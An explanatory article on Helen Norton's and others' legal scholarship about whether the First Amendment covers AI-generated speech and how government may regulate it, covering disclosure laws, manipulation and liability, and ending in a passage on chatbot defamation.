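# Helen Norton on free speech rights and the First Amendment status of AI

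## Who is Helen Norton, and what has she asked about AI and free speech?

Helen Norton is an American legal scholar who works mainly on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech. She holds the Rothgerber Chair in Constitutional Law at the University of Colorado. Since 2016 she has written, alone and with colleagues, about whether the First Amendment covers machine-produced words and, if so, what government may do about them. She argues that very little in American law excludes AI speech from the First Amendment, and that the same law leaves government a good deal of room to protect the people who hear or read that speech.

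Norton came to teaching from civil rights work, including a senior post at the US Justice Department. According to the University of Colorado School of Law's profile *Helen Norton*, she also serves as a deputy solicitor general for Colorado's attorney general. Her publications, which the school lists separately, often deal with lies and powerful speakers. They include *The Government's Lies and the Constitution* (2015), *Truth and Lies in the Workplace* (2016) and a 2019 book on the government's own speech. Much of this work considers speech from the perspective of listeners, who often know less than the speaker and can't easily check what they are told. It also dealt with nonhuman speakers such as cities and companies, for which courts have had to find rules, so AI was not such an unusual subject for her to take up.

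### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

American courts handle a free speech claim in two steps. They first ask whether the First Amendment applies to the communication, which scholars call coverage. If it does, they ask whether the claim defeats the law in question, which is protection. Wu uses these terms in *Machine Speech* (2013), following the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer.

Suppose a company falsely advertises that its pills cure arthritis. The advertisement is speech, so the company can raise the First Amendment against a law that forbids it, but the company will lose. In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018), Norton summarises the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision as allowing government to ban false or misleading commercial speech outright because it has no value to listeners. Truthful advertising for a legal product is protected, though less than a political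 pamphlet is.

Coverage can also change over time. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution put no restraint on the regulation of purely commercial advertising, and in 1976 it reversed itself. Lawyers also use "covered" and "protected" inconsistently. Wu lists false statements of fact, along with incitement and obscenity, among the things that the Court does not recognise as speech, and by that usage the arthritis advertisement isn't covered at all. Courts often write "protected" where they mean only that the First Amendment applies. A headline that calls some kind of computer output "protected speech" may therefore mean only that the First Amendment applies to it, not that the government is barred from regulating it.

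When the First Amendment covers an activity, the government must justify regulating it. A legislature can regulate uncovered activity for almost any sensible reason, but courts usually test laws regulating covered activity under strict or intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary, and many laws pass.

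The test a court applies depends largely on what the law targets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), Sunstein separates three kinds of restriction on AI: those based on viewpoint, those based on content but neutral between viewpoints, and those indifferent to content. A law that stopped chatbots from criticising the governor would discriminate by viewpoint. A law that stopped them from discussing elections at all would be based on content but neutral between viewpoints, and a limit on the volume of talking billboards would be indifferent to content. Courts normally apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that are indifferent to content and strict scrutiny to laws that single out opinions or subjects. Restrictions on advertising fall under a separate, less strict test.

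### Are search results somebody's speech?

When Norton began writing about AI, the debate over free speech and search engines was already more than a decade old. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma rejected a claim over Google's page rankings because it considered the rankings constitutionally protected opinions. In 2007 a court in Delaware refused to order Google and Microsoft to list a plaintiff's site prominently, reasoning that search engine companies, like newspapers, may decide what not to say. Neither court explained its reasoning in much detail.

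Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the detailed case for Google. Competitors were complaining that Google placed its own specialised results above theirs, and Google commissioned a white paper from him in reply. He introduced it on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, in a post titled *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, where he said he wrote it "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic".

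In the published version of *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, Volokh and Falk (2012) compare a page of search results to the front page of a newspaper. An editor chooses a few wire stories out of thousands and decides which go above the fold, and a search engine also chooses and ranks. Software does the sorting, but it reflects the opinions of the people who wrote it about what users will find helpful. For example, Google began to rank pages by the number of links pointing to them because its engineers judged links to be a good measure of a site's worth. Volokh and Falk therefore argue that the results are the corporation's speech, just as an article by a staff reporter is the newspaper's, though they limit the claim to results that nobody had paid for.

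They also gave another reason, much more briefly: speech has First Amendment value for the people who read it, and automation only increases that value. This reason doesn't require a human editor. Norton's work would rely on it, since the engineers' judgments matter much less to her.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, thought the simple version of the argument protected too much. If the First Amendment covers any program that sends its audience a message, it covers car alarms, because an algorithm decides when the alarm should sound and everybody on the street understands what it means. Wu argued that the simple test ignores function. He read the cases as already excluding two kinds of communication. Carriers such as Federal Express and the telephone company move other people's messages without choosing among them. Other communications are tools, like a navigational chart or a contract,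 which perform a task instead of putting forward an idea. Warnings, directions and status signals from computers are tools in this sense too.

Wu's rule of thumb separates a "speech product" from a "communication tool". A video game is a speech product, because its makers use it to convey their ideas. A typewriter is a communication tool. Hemingway may have written *The Sun Also Rises* on a Royal typewriter, but the Royal company did not decide what he wrote. In 2013, Wu considered Twitter closer to a typewriter and thought the speech on it belonged mostly to its users. He admitted that the boundary was imperfect, but argued that if every communication counted as speech, judges would have to decide contract disputes and securities cases as constitutional questions.

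This works well for car alarms and satellite navigation, but less well for a program that writes an essay on request. Such a program looks like a tool because it performs a task for its user, but it produces ideas in prose, and those ideas are usually what the user wanted. Wu himself classed search engines, and what he called automated concierges, as hard cases.

A New York court reached the search engine question in 2014. A group of writers and activists who promote democracy in China had sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, for $16 million. They alleged that Baidu deliberately kept articles about the democracy movement and the Tiananmen Square events out of its results in the United States. Furman (2014), in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*, threw the suit out. The judge quoted Volokh and Falk at length, accepted that ranking by algorithm still involves human judgment, and wrote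 that there was "a strong argument" for shielding search results from most regulation. (Baidu's own lawyers, he remarked, had cited neither the earlier rulings nor any of the scholarship.)

The ruling was a less complete victory for the newspaper comparison than people often suggest. Furman left open whether antitrust law could apply to search engines, and whether a search engine could be liable for false statements about its methods. He also said that he did not need to settle the scholarly debate, because the plaintiffs' own complaint accused Baidu of designing its system to disfavour certain political views. A company that does that on purpose is exercising editorial control, whatever may be true of other search engines. Because the decision rests on a conscious human choice, it offers little help with a machine whose particular words nobody chose.

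### Alexa and the two questions

A murder investigation in Arkansas extended the argument to voice assistants. In November 2015 Victor Collins was found dead in a hot tub at James Bates's house in Bentonville. Prosecutors charged Bates with murder, and the police obtained a warrant for recordings from his Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers questions through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. On 17 February 2017 Amazon moved to quash the warrant.

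Most of the motion concerned customers. Amazon had won a 2010 case in North Carolina over tax collectors' demands for purchase histories (Fortune, 2017), and it now argued similarly that people will ask fewer questions if the police can read them. It also claimed First Amendment protection for Alexa's answers, partly because a response may contain expressive material such as a podcast or an audiobook, according to ABA Journal's *Alexa's responses to customers are protected by the First Amendment*. Margot Kaminski, a law and technology scholar then at Ohio State University, told Popular Science for *Amazon Echo and the internet of things that spy on you* that Amazon was drawing on cases that connect privacy with free expression, because government surveillance of what people read, listen to or search for affects their intellectual freedom. The magazine thought the case was unlikely to be decided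 on whether Alexa had speech rights. The court never ruled on the dispute, because Bates agreed to hand over the recordings and Amazon dropped its objection.

Kaminski was by then writing about AI speech with Norton and Toni Massaro, a constitutional scholar at the University of Arizona. The three discussed the case in a March 2017 article for Slate, which Low (2017) reposted on his blog as *Does Amazon's Alexa Have Free Speech Rights?* In it, they separate two questions that had been treated as one in the publicity.

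One question is whether Alexa's answers are Amazon's speech. Amazon said they are, which repeats the debate over search engines, except that Alexa speaks its answers instead of listing links. Amazon never claimed that Alexa had rights of its own. Massaro told Forbes, in a remark that FindLaw repeats, that the case has "a protected speaker" as long as Alexa can be regarded as Amazon. The argument holds as long as someone can trace what the machine says to its programmers' choices.

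Norton and her co-authors mostly ask whether the First Amendment could cover the output of a machine that has no identifiable human author. The 2016 article describes machine speech as "theirs, not ours, with no human creator or director in sight", a passage that a University of Richmond law and technology journal quoted when it covered the Bates case.

The 2016 and 2017 articles separate questions about weak AI from questions about strong AI. Weak AI carries out narrow tasks in ways that trace back to its programmers' decisions, and the Slate article puts the Alexa of 2017 in this category. Courts might well treat what such a system says as an extension of its programmers' rights. *Siri-ously 2.0* (Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, 2017) defines strong AI as "as-yet-hypothetical machines that can actually think". It takes no position on whether anyone will ever build one, but uses this extreme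 case to examine how much it matters in free speech law whether a speaker is human.

These labels fit current chatbots poorly. A chatbot that will discuss almost anything does not perform a narrow task, and its makers do not choose its sentences, but people still disagree about whether it thinks. Strong AI is defined by thinking, while the legal difficulty comes from the lack of a human author, which does not require the system to have a mind. Massaro and Norton (2016), in *Siri-ously?*, had already framed the problem as speech without "a locatable and accountable human creator". The abstract of Norton's newest essay, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026), also assumes that nobody can identify a human speaker as the creator of an AI system's words and images, and it does not mention thinking.

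In 2013, Wu considered whether a computer could itself hold speech rights and thought it highly unlikely "at least at this stage". He compared computers to Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners collected donations from people who enjoyed hearing him say "I love you". When their city demanded a business licence, the owners argued, among other things, that it had infringed Blackie's freedom of speech. A federal appeals court replied in 1983 that a cat is not a person and that Blackie could speak for himself anyway. Wu's best guess about why courts treat corporations' speech claims more favourably than cats' was that judges respond to the quality of the speech and the sense that intelligent choices lie behind it. That is a weaker reason to deny computers speech rights as machines improve, and they have improved greatly since 2013.

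Speech by machines with no human author became a practical question once chatbots arrived. Salib (2024) describes a growing body of scholarship in which writers assume that AI output must be somebody's protected speech and disagree only about whose. Some say it is the programmers'. Salib cites Massaro and Norton for the view that nothing in existing law "rules out" the possibility that sufficiently complex AIs already have First Amendment rights of their own. In their articles, Massaro and Norton say that the First Amendment may cover such speech, mostly for reasons that concern the humans who listen to it, so Salib's description is a little misleading in making them sound like advocates for AIs.

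### Norton's writings on AI

- 2016: *Siri-ously? Free Speech Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, with Massaro, in the Northwestern University Law Review.
- 2017: *Siri-ously 2.0: What Artificial Intelligence Reveals About the First Amendment*, with Massaro and Kaminski, in the Minnesota Law Review; also the Slate article on Alexa.
- 2018: *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, alone, in the Seattle University Law Review; also a commentary in Ronald Collins and David Skover's book *Robotica*, and a handbook chapter with Massaro.
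- 2026: *Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution*, alone, an essay on the research repository SSRN.

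## Why do Norton and her co-authors say the First Amendment could cover AI speech?

The two "Siri-ously" articles begin with the reasons people give for protecting speech. A reason that applies only to human speakers would exclude AI. Massaro and Norton reviewed the main reasons in 2016, and again with Kaminski in 2017, and found only one that might exclude AI. They then looked in court decisions for a requirement that the speaker be human, and found none.

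Massaro and colleagues apply the theories to an imaginary case in which an AI influenced by Tolstoy writes a set of novels about the 2016 election. Higby (2021) considers the example under each theory in *Navigating the Speech Rights of Autonomous Robots*.

### What is free speech for?

The democratic theory protects speech because voters need information and argument to govern themselves. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn held that not everybody has to speak, so long as "everything worth saying shall be said". Massaro and Norton reason that the speaker's identity should then be irrelevant. If an AI's novels add something to political debate, banning them deprives voters of as much as banning the same novels by a human author would. They also borrow from Robert Post, a First Amendment scholar who thinks corporations have no original speech rights but still contribute to public discourse.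 An AI could likewise contribute without having original speech rights.

Some democratic theories are less favorable to AI speech. Jack Balkin, whom Higby also cites, values a democratic culture because it gives ordinary people a fair chance to help make the meanings that shape them. That chance might well be smaller if machines wrote most novels.

The marketplace theory protects speech because open competition between ideas helps people find the truth. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic statement of it in a 1919 dissent. On this theory, the novels deserve coverage if they help readers towards truth, knowledge or enlightenment, and a sound argument is just as sound when a machine produces it. Higby quotes Jared Schroeder's worry that nonhuman communicators will flood the market, crowd out human discussion and leave citizens with a false idea of what the public thinks. That is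 a serious problem for anyone who assumes that more speech is better, but it doesn't show that machine output isn't speech, since a troll farm with human staff can flood the market too.

Autonomy theories protect speech because people should be able to run their own lives. Massaro and Norton call them "arguably the most promising and most potentially limiting" source of speech rights for strong AI. They are promising because readers have autonomy. Readers need information to make up their own minds, and machines supply it, so a government that suppressed machine-written novels would interfere with what readers may learn and think.

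Some free speech theories are about the speaker, which limits how well they support covering AI speech. If the government burns a woman's bad poems, which nobody else would ever have read, it still wrongs her, because writing them was part of living her life. It is much harder to say whom the government wrongs when it deletes a machine's poems. In 1992 the legal theorist Lawrence Solum listed what people commonly think a machine lacks: a soul, consciousness, intentionality, feelings, interests and free will. He didn't think the list settled the matter, since emotion, for example, might turn out to be a computational process. Norton, writing alone in 2018, treated speaker autonomy as the only free speech theory that doesn't focus on listeners. She recalled her prediction with Massaro that AI speech would press this theory's defenders to say more exactly which speakers they mean.

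The exception may matter less than it seems to, because one good reason is enough for coverage. The First Amendment covers the unread poems although they inform no voters. It could equally cover the Tolstoyan novels for their readers' sake, even if the machine has no autonomy to respect. Anyone who wants to exclude AI has to argue that human liberty is the main point of free speech, not one of several. The late C. Edwin Baker argued this for years. Ann Bartow, who reviewed the 2017 article for the online journal Jotwell, wished he could join the debate and imagined him challenging Norton and her co-authors to put human liberty at the centre of the First Amendment.

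The negative theory protects speech because nobody should trust officials to decide what is true or worth hearing, so the speech doesn't have to do any good. Higby quotes the constitutional scholar Kathleen Sullivan, who wrote that on this view the Free Speech Clause is "indifferent to a speaker's identity or qualities". The novels would then be protected from any law with an illegitimate motive, whoever or whatever wrote them.

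The negative theory reaches furthest. Massaro and colleagues suggest that it might even cover messages between AIs, if the government restricted them to suppress their content or viewpoint. No human is listening in that case, so the suggestion fits awkwardly with Norton's later summary, in which even the negative theory exists mainly to protect listeners from the government. One could reply that a government that censors AI messages for their viewpoint will soon keep those viewpoints from people too, but this reply relies on a prediction about governments and connects the theory to human listeners only indirectly.

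### Corporations, cruel speakers and cats

The co-authors also consider which speakers courts already protect, because theories of free speech are not law. Corporations are their main example. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public doesn't depend on its source. It extended this reasoning in *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections. Justice Scalia added in a concurrence that the First Amendment is "written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". If a company can have speech rights, a speaker need not be human. As Bartow reports the argument, it may be enough that humans benefit in the background.

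The comparison between corporations and AI has a gap, because the corporate cases show that a speaker can be an artificial entity but not that it can have no people behind it. Salib points out in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that corporations have speech rights only because the people who make them up do. Scalia's own sentence supports this point. After saying that the First Amendment's text excludes no category of speaker, Scalia lists the categories he has in mind, which are single individuals, partnerships of individuals and associations of individuals.

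One objection to protecting AI speech is that a speaker should at least be capable of feeling. According to Jotwell, the co-authors reply that AI is becoming more emotionally expressive and that free speech law ignores emotion anyway, since it protects cruel, racist and sexist speech however much it hurts. That protection shows that judges don't require speakers to be kind, but it doesn't show that a speaker can lack feelings altogether, because even a callous person has them. For speakers with no feelings, the co-authors rely on the example of corporations.

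The appeals court that turned away Blackie the Talking Cat could say that he was not a person. The co-authors can't exclude animals for that reason, because they don't think a speaker has to be human. They say instead that animals, unlike computers, are not there to serve human needs for information. The same reasoning would exclude waves and clouds, which nobody made to inform anyone.

This answer is sensible, but it changes the argument. A sailor may learn more from the waves than from most pamphlets, so value to the recipient can't be what separates speech from everything else. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that hearing a tree fall does not make the tree a speaker. The sea is excluded because no human purpose lies behind it, so the argument depends on humans again, this time as makers rather than speakers. But a test of purpose would cover much else, including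 smoke alarms, which people also build to inform others, and Wu had already objected to treating alarms as speech.

### What exactly do the articles claim?

Readers often take the articles to claim more than they do. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026), for instance, summarises them as arguing that AI speech "is protected". The authors are partly to blame. In their conference abstract for the 2016 article, reproduced in University of Miami's *Helen Norton and Toni Massaro on 'Siriously?'*, they asked whether the First Amendment would ever "protect" AI speech. They used "cover" instead in the published abstract, but opened the 2017 abstract by saying that the First Amendment "may protect" speech by strong AI.

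Massaro and Norton argue that if strong AI ever exists, current theory and doctrine offer few grounds for denying First Amendment coverage to its speech. A law restricting that speech could still be valid. They call the outcomes they describe "possible, but not inevitable", and they hope that thinking about them may lead people to reconsider the doctrine.

In their 2017 abstract, Massaro and colleagues say that free speech law now permits extensions that may seem "exceedingly odd, counterintuitive, and perhaps even dangerous", and they attribute this to the law, not the technology. They add in the article that contemporary doctrine makes convincing limits hard to formulate. Finding it absurd to give a machine's words constitutional coverage therefore doesn't refute their argument. They might reply that courts have spent decades removing the principles that would have ruled it out.

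The articles' restriction to machines that think is less secure than their other qualifications, because most of the argument doesn't need the machine to think. Voters can learn from a program that understands nothing, and a government can censor such a program for bad reasons. Thinking matters mainly to the speaker autonomy theory, which the argument can do without. So if the reasoning is good, it probably also applies to the chatbots people use now. Norton's 2026 essay moves toward this view. Its abstract, on Legal Theory Blog, describes coverage of generative AI's output as a guardrail against "self-interested or clumsy" regulation, which is the negative theory again. But the essay only assumes that the output counts as "speech".

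Some people accept this account of the law but object to the result. Higby agrees that theory and doctrine raise few barriers to covering AI speech, but concludes that AI speakers should not have the same rights as people. Lessig (2021) argues in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* that the First Amendment should not cover machine speech once it is sophisticated enough. According to Salib, Lessig thinks an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine would protect such speech, and takes that as a reason to rethink the doctrine.

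### Is anybody communicating?

Salib denies that existing law leads to First Amendment coverage of AI speech. He argues that when a system like ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, and he considers each possible speaker in turn.

Salib argues that developers aren't the speakers of a model's output, because they neither write nor understand the rules that produce it. The model acquires those rules in training, and they are too complex for anyone to read or use to predict what it will produce. Nor do developers want the model to express anything in particular, since it is useful because it can produce almost any text on any subject. Salib gives the example of asking a model for its favourite number. It could give infinitely many answers, and its programmers would disown nearly all of them. He compares developers to parents, who make a child's speech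 possible without speaking through the child.

The reply isn't the user's speech either, any more than a friend's reply would be, because people ask a chatbot questions to get something they didn't already have in mind.

That leaves the AI and the company. Salib rejects the AI's claim without a theory of personhood, relying on what he calls the "boring observation" that the Constitution currently gives speech rights only to humans within the legal and territorial reach of the United States. That excludes most of the world's people and all machines. The company's claim fails because its rights derive from those of its human members, and none of them said what the chatbot said.

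Salib cares about this because it affects safety laws. A law meant to prevent a model from helping someone make a pandemic virus has to restrict the model's outputs well before the harm is close. If those outputs are fully protected speech, the law faces strict scrutiny or the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets government punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Salib thinks that some narrow laws might survive, but that the most effective ones would be hard to defend in court.

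Salib's argument about users seems too quick. It works for someone who asks a factual question and reads the answer, but less well for a candidate who has a chatbot draft a leaflet, rewrites half of it and hands it out. *Silicon Speech* (Lensing, 2026) reports that Volokh defended users in a debate at Vanderbilt Law School, calling AI output "a joint effort" between the user and the company and saying that users have rights both as speakers and as listeners. Salib does allow that AI can be a tool for producing protected speech, which covers part of the leaflet case, but then much depends on where the tool stops and the speech begins.

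The argument about the AI's own rights is stronger, and it answers anyone who says that machines hold such rights today. But it weakens the listener argument much less, because that argument doesn't require machines to have rights. This reply comes from Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, not from Norton. They note that the First Amendment likely protects the words of foreign governments and of the long dead because living people have a right to receive them, and they say the same of AI programs.

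Salib accepts that listeners have such an interest, but he thinks it entitles AI output to a lesser protection, like that applied when government regulates listening, loudspeakers or theatres, with intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. So he disagrees with Norton less than his title suggests. He concedes that the First Amendment covers AI output and argues about how much protection it provides.

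A listener-centred argument can't settle that by itself. It can show that a ban on chatbots' answers about abortion deprives the people who would have read them, but not that their loss calls for the same scrutiny as the silencing of a human speaker. Salib has his own difficulty with a law that forbids chatbots to criticise the governor. He gives lawmakers "significant, but not limitless" discretion, and this law would presumably exceed it. But if nobody is speaking, a judge who wants to be strict has to rely on the readers' interests or the governor's motives, which are both on Norton's list of reasons. Virus recipes are harder for Norton, because she would regulate speech to protect the people who receive it, and most victims of a pandemic will never have seen the recipe.

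### Words in the sand

Siraganian (2021), in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, disputes an assumption that most of these lawyers share, that a machine's output is language. She criticizes Collins and Skover's *Robotica*, not the "Siri-ously" articles. Collins and Skover defend what they call "intentionless free speech". They take from literary critics of the 1970s the idea that readers make the meaning of a text, and conclude that a robot's lack of intentions is irrelevant if someone finds its output meaningful and useful. Siraganian's objection is still relevant to Norton, who in 2018 quoted Collins and Skover's conclusion and wrote that she and her co-authors had "similarly concluded" that little in First Amendment law bars coverage of robotic speech.

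Siraganian relies on an example that the critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels published in 1982. Someone walking on a beach finds a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand. A wave washes up and recedes, leaving a second stanza below the first. The only possible explanations are that some agent, perhaps Wordsworth's ghost or a living sea, meant to write the poem, or that erosion made the marks by accident. Accidental marks only look like words, so there is nothing to interpret. On this view, the reader can't supply a missing meaning, because reading the marks as a poem already assumes that somebody meant them.

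So if Siri has no intentions, its output resembles language without being language. The output may still be useful, as many products are, but that doesn't make it speech. Siraganian also questions the word "useful". She imagines Siri answering every query with a conspiracy theory about Satan-worshipping elites, and cites a December 2020 poll in which 17% of American adults thought the theory was true and 37% didn't know whether it was. If the test is value to the receiver, that output would pass for many receivers.

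The Satanist example is a smaller problem for Norton than the sand example. People are free to print conspiracy theories, so the Satanist example shows at most that the First Amendment would cover worthless speech, which it already does. A lawyer could answer the sand example by saying that courts don't need a theory of meaning. If officials raked over the stanzas because they disliked the poem's politics, they would be suppressing an idea, whatever a critic says about the marks. Norton hasn't made this reply to Siraganian, but it follows from the distrust of government that she and her co-authors describe. The reply works against censorship, but it gives no reason to treat an ordinary safety rule for chatbots as a speech regulation.

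A listener-centred reply could add that chatbots are not much like waves, because companies build them to inform people and train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Their sentences make sense because of that design and training, so they are more valuable to readers than any words waves are likely to form. But this doesn't answer Siraganian's objection that no one means the particular sentence a chatbot produces.

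But Siraganian's objection does little to weaken the original 2016 and 2017 claim. Knapp and Michaels said the only real issue about computers was whether they can have intentions, and Siraganian treats this as an empirical question whose answer still seemed to be no in 2021. Strong AI would presumably mean what it said, so its output would be language by her own standard. Her objection is stronger against extending the argument to systems that don't think, as Norton's 2026 essay may do.

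Alexander Tsesis of Florida State University has recently brought the objection into constitutional law. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech*, 2026), he says that language models entirely lack intentionality and reason, and that scholars who stress the value of the models' output to audiences pay too little attention to the absence of consciousness. But a system might reason without being conscious, and then it would matter a great deal whether the First Amendment requires reason or consciousness. The author's consciousness seems to add very little for a reader who only wants to know whether an argument is sound.

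Kaminski has since moved away from this question. In *Constructing AI Speech* (2024), she and Meg Leta Jones, a technology scholar at Georgetown, reject asking whether AI "disrupts" the law. They observe that the lack of human intent is a puzzle in First Amendment law, which deals with speech and speakers, but not in consumer protection law, risk regulation or the law of content moderation.

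## How could government regulate AI speech on Norton's approach?

Norton would have the First Amendment cover AI speech because people benefit from receiving it, so government has a reason to regulate that speech when it harms them. Massaro and Norton made this point from the start, arguing in 2016 that the law supports "regulating, as well as protecting" nonhuman speech for the sake of the people who hear or read it.

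The position is easier to defend for machines than for people, because the woman with the bad poems has her own claim to write them. If the First Amendment covers a machine's poems only for their readers' sake, the only claims against a law that protects readers belong to readers who want the poems anyway.

### When speech is cheap

Norton developed the idea alone in her 2018 essay, a response to Collins and Skover, who would protect robotic speech for its "utility" to the people who receive it. Norton accepts much of this, but points out that robots make speech cheap to produce and plentiful, which can leave listeners worse off. She borrows Wu's observation that attention is now scarcer than speech. Someone who wants to silence a critic can now bury her posts under thousands of automated messages instead of censoring her. Norton also cites the Russian bots that spread propaganda before the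 2016 US election.

Norton and Massaro warn in *Free Speech and Democracy* (2021) that both governments and powerful private actors can use cheap speech to control what others say. The supply of cheap speech has grown since then, and mass-produced synthetic content now makes up most new material on the open web, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms*.

Listeners also want different things. Trolls post cruel messages to upset strangers, and other trolls enjoy the messages because they upset the targets. Simply adding up usefulness to listeners would count that enjoyment in the messages' favour. Norton remarks that people who are quick to see value in such speech may be the least likely to feel its harm. Value to listeners therefore can't settle a case until someone decides which listeners count, and she offers no general formula for that.

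She relies instead on two areas where the law already favours listeners who know less than the speaker. One is commercial speech, where the listeners are consumers. Under *Central Hudson*, government can ban false or misleading advertising, but it can restrict truthful advertising for legal products only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The test for required disclosures is easier to meet. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court held that states can require advertisers to disclose facts if the requirement is "reasonably related" to preventing deception.

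The other area is professional speech. A doctor who tells her patient to treat cancer with vinegar can lose her licence, because the patient depends on her knowledge and can't easily check it. This model looks weaker than it did when Norton wrote. In June 2018 the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made pregnancy centres tell patients about abortion services. The Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, though states can still punish malpractice.

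Norton concludes from these models that government may regulate robotic speech to protect listeners from coercion, deception and discrimination. She adds that markets, social norms or the design of the technology may sometimes work better than law. Her list leaves out speech that only persuades people of something officials dislike, so it wouldn't support a ban on machine-written novels that make voters cynical. An official could still call the novels deceptive, and whether the ban survived would then depend on how closely a court examined that claim.

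### Disclosing that a message comes from a robot

The 2018 essay ends by proposing that government may require truthful disclosure of a message's robotic origin. People use the source of a message to judge how far to trust it. Norton notes that the Supreme Court, which seldom permits regulation of campaign speech, has repeatedly upheld laws that make campaign donors and speakers identify themselves. In her view, anonymity usually helps speakers and harms listeners. She makes an exception for speakers who reasonably fear retaliation, such as whistle-blowers, because listeners gain when those people can speak anonymously.

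Google's Duplex, a 2018 system that phones restaurants and hairdressers to book appointments, is a good example in support of the labeling proposal. It imitates human "ums" and pauses, so the receptionist is unlikely to know that she is talking to a machine unless Google tells her. A label is less useful to someone who has opened a chatbot app and already knows it is a machine.

Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, find that laws requiring bots to identify themselves are harder to write than they look. A rule that covers every bot needs a justification in every setting where bots speak. Lamo and Calo see one for advertising and electioneering, but not for art. They mention @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts story ideas that may or may not come from a program. An artist who works with that uncertainty couldn't tell the same story if the law required a label.

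Labels may also do little about political bots, which cause much of their damage by acting in large numbers. Labelled bots can still inflate a candidate's following, push a topic into the trending lists or flood a hashtag with nonsense.

Lamo and Calo worry most about enforcement. They imagine an eccentric Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician, who reports it to a prosecutor as an undisclosed bot. The prosecutor can investigate only by finding out who runs the account. If a person runs it, she has to give up her anonymity to prove that she is human, although the Supreme Court held in *McIntyre* (1995) that Ohio couldn't make people put their names on campaign leaflets. Lamo and Calo wrote in 2019 that most bots gave themselves away in conversation, but today's chatbots don't, so the person running the account can't clear herself by chatting with an investigator.

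Norton's exception for people who fear retaliation doesn't fully solve this. Her rule requires only that robots be labelled, not that anyone give a name, but a human account owner loses her anonymity when the rule is wrongly enforced against her. A workable law would therefore need some way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. Lamo and Calo suggest that a platform or another third party could vouch for the account, or that the law could penalise people who try to silence somebody by falsely reporting her as a bot.

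They also fear that labels will make censorship easier. Once every bot is labelled, a platform can filter out all bot speech, and a foreign government can block it, including speech that criticises that government. On a listener-centred view, a reader's choice to filter out bots differs from a government's decision to block them for everybody, which takes that choice away.

Lamo and Calo recommend using existing law first, then regulating particular kinds of bots in particular settings. California's law does roughly this, since it applies only to bots that mislead people to sell something or influence a vote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* suggests that law as a template. Norton's proposal is also strongest in this narrower form, because her best precedents come from advertising and campaigns.

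### Manipulation

Some harmful influence involves neither lies nor threats. Suppose a companion app detects that a user is loneliest after midnight and offers him a more expensive subscription then. The offer is accurate and he is free to refuse it, so the app has neither deceived nor coerced him. *Online Manipulation* defines manipulation as hidden influence. The offer fits that definition if he doesn't know why it came at that time.

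In *Manipulation and the First Amendment* (2021), Norton draws on the work of ethicists to argue that manipulation can do harm distinct from that of coercion and deception, and that government's interest in preventing it is strong enough to justify suitably tailored laws. Current law mostly does not go that far. Dickinson explains in *Dark patterns on the web are designed to manipulate you* that the law on manipulative web design targets lies, misleading cues and coercive obstacles, but not every high-pressure design.

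Norton also suggests that manipulative interfaces and similar design choices may be conduct, not speech, in which case the First Amendment wouldn't cover them. It has never covered every use of language, and collecting data and giving instructions to a machine are arguably actions rather than expression. But she assumes for the sake of argument that courts may treat these practices as speech, and asks how government could still regulate them.

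The conduct argument fits part of the midnight example, since tracking the user's moods and timing the offer look like conduct. But if the app also tells him it will miss him when he goes, the words themselves influence him, and it is much harder to argue that a law against them doesn't regulate speech. The argument could also justify too much. If instructions to machines are never speech, a state could order a company to train its chatbot not to criticise the governor and call that a regulation of conduct. Such an order would be impermissible under Norton's negative theory, so a court would have to consider the law's aim as well as the part of the system it regulates.

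### Speakers without a state of mind

Norton's November 2026 essay, *Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution*, considers which free speech rules depend on a human speaker. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, it assumes that generative AI's output has no identifiable human creator but still counts as "speech."

Some rules require proof of a culpable mental state before a speaker is liable, even for speech that would otherwise be unprotected. Norton says these rules keep people from withholding valuable speech out of fear and ensure that the law punishes only speakers who are morally to blame. She argues that AI output raises neither concern, so the rules shouldn't apply when government regulates it. In her view, applying them would shield AI output from liability for endangering the people who use it.

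According to Jotwell, Norton and her co-authors thought in their 2017 article that courts might find a way around an AI's lack of a culpable mental state in defamation cases. Judges could treat the AI as a dependent legal person, or find some other way to let it sue and be sued, and could have it unplugged if it lost. Norton's 2026 position doesn't require the AI to be a party. That is better for people seeking damages, because unplugging a chatbot doesn't compensate them, but someone still has to pay, and in practice that will usually be the company.

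### A false accusation

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about her county treasurer, and it replies that he pleaded guilty to embezzlement in 2019, when he has never been charged with anything. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a real mistake of this kind, in which an AI output treated an aerospace professor and a convicted terrorist as the same person.

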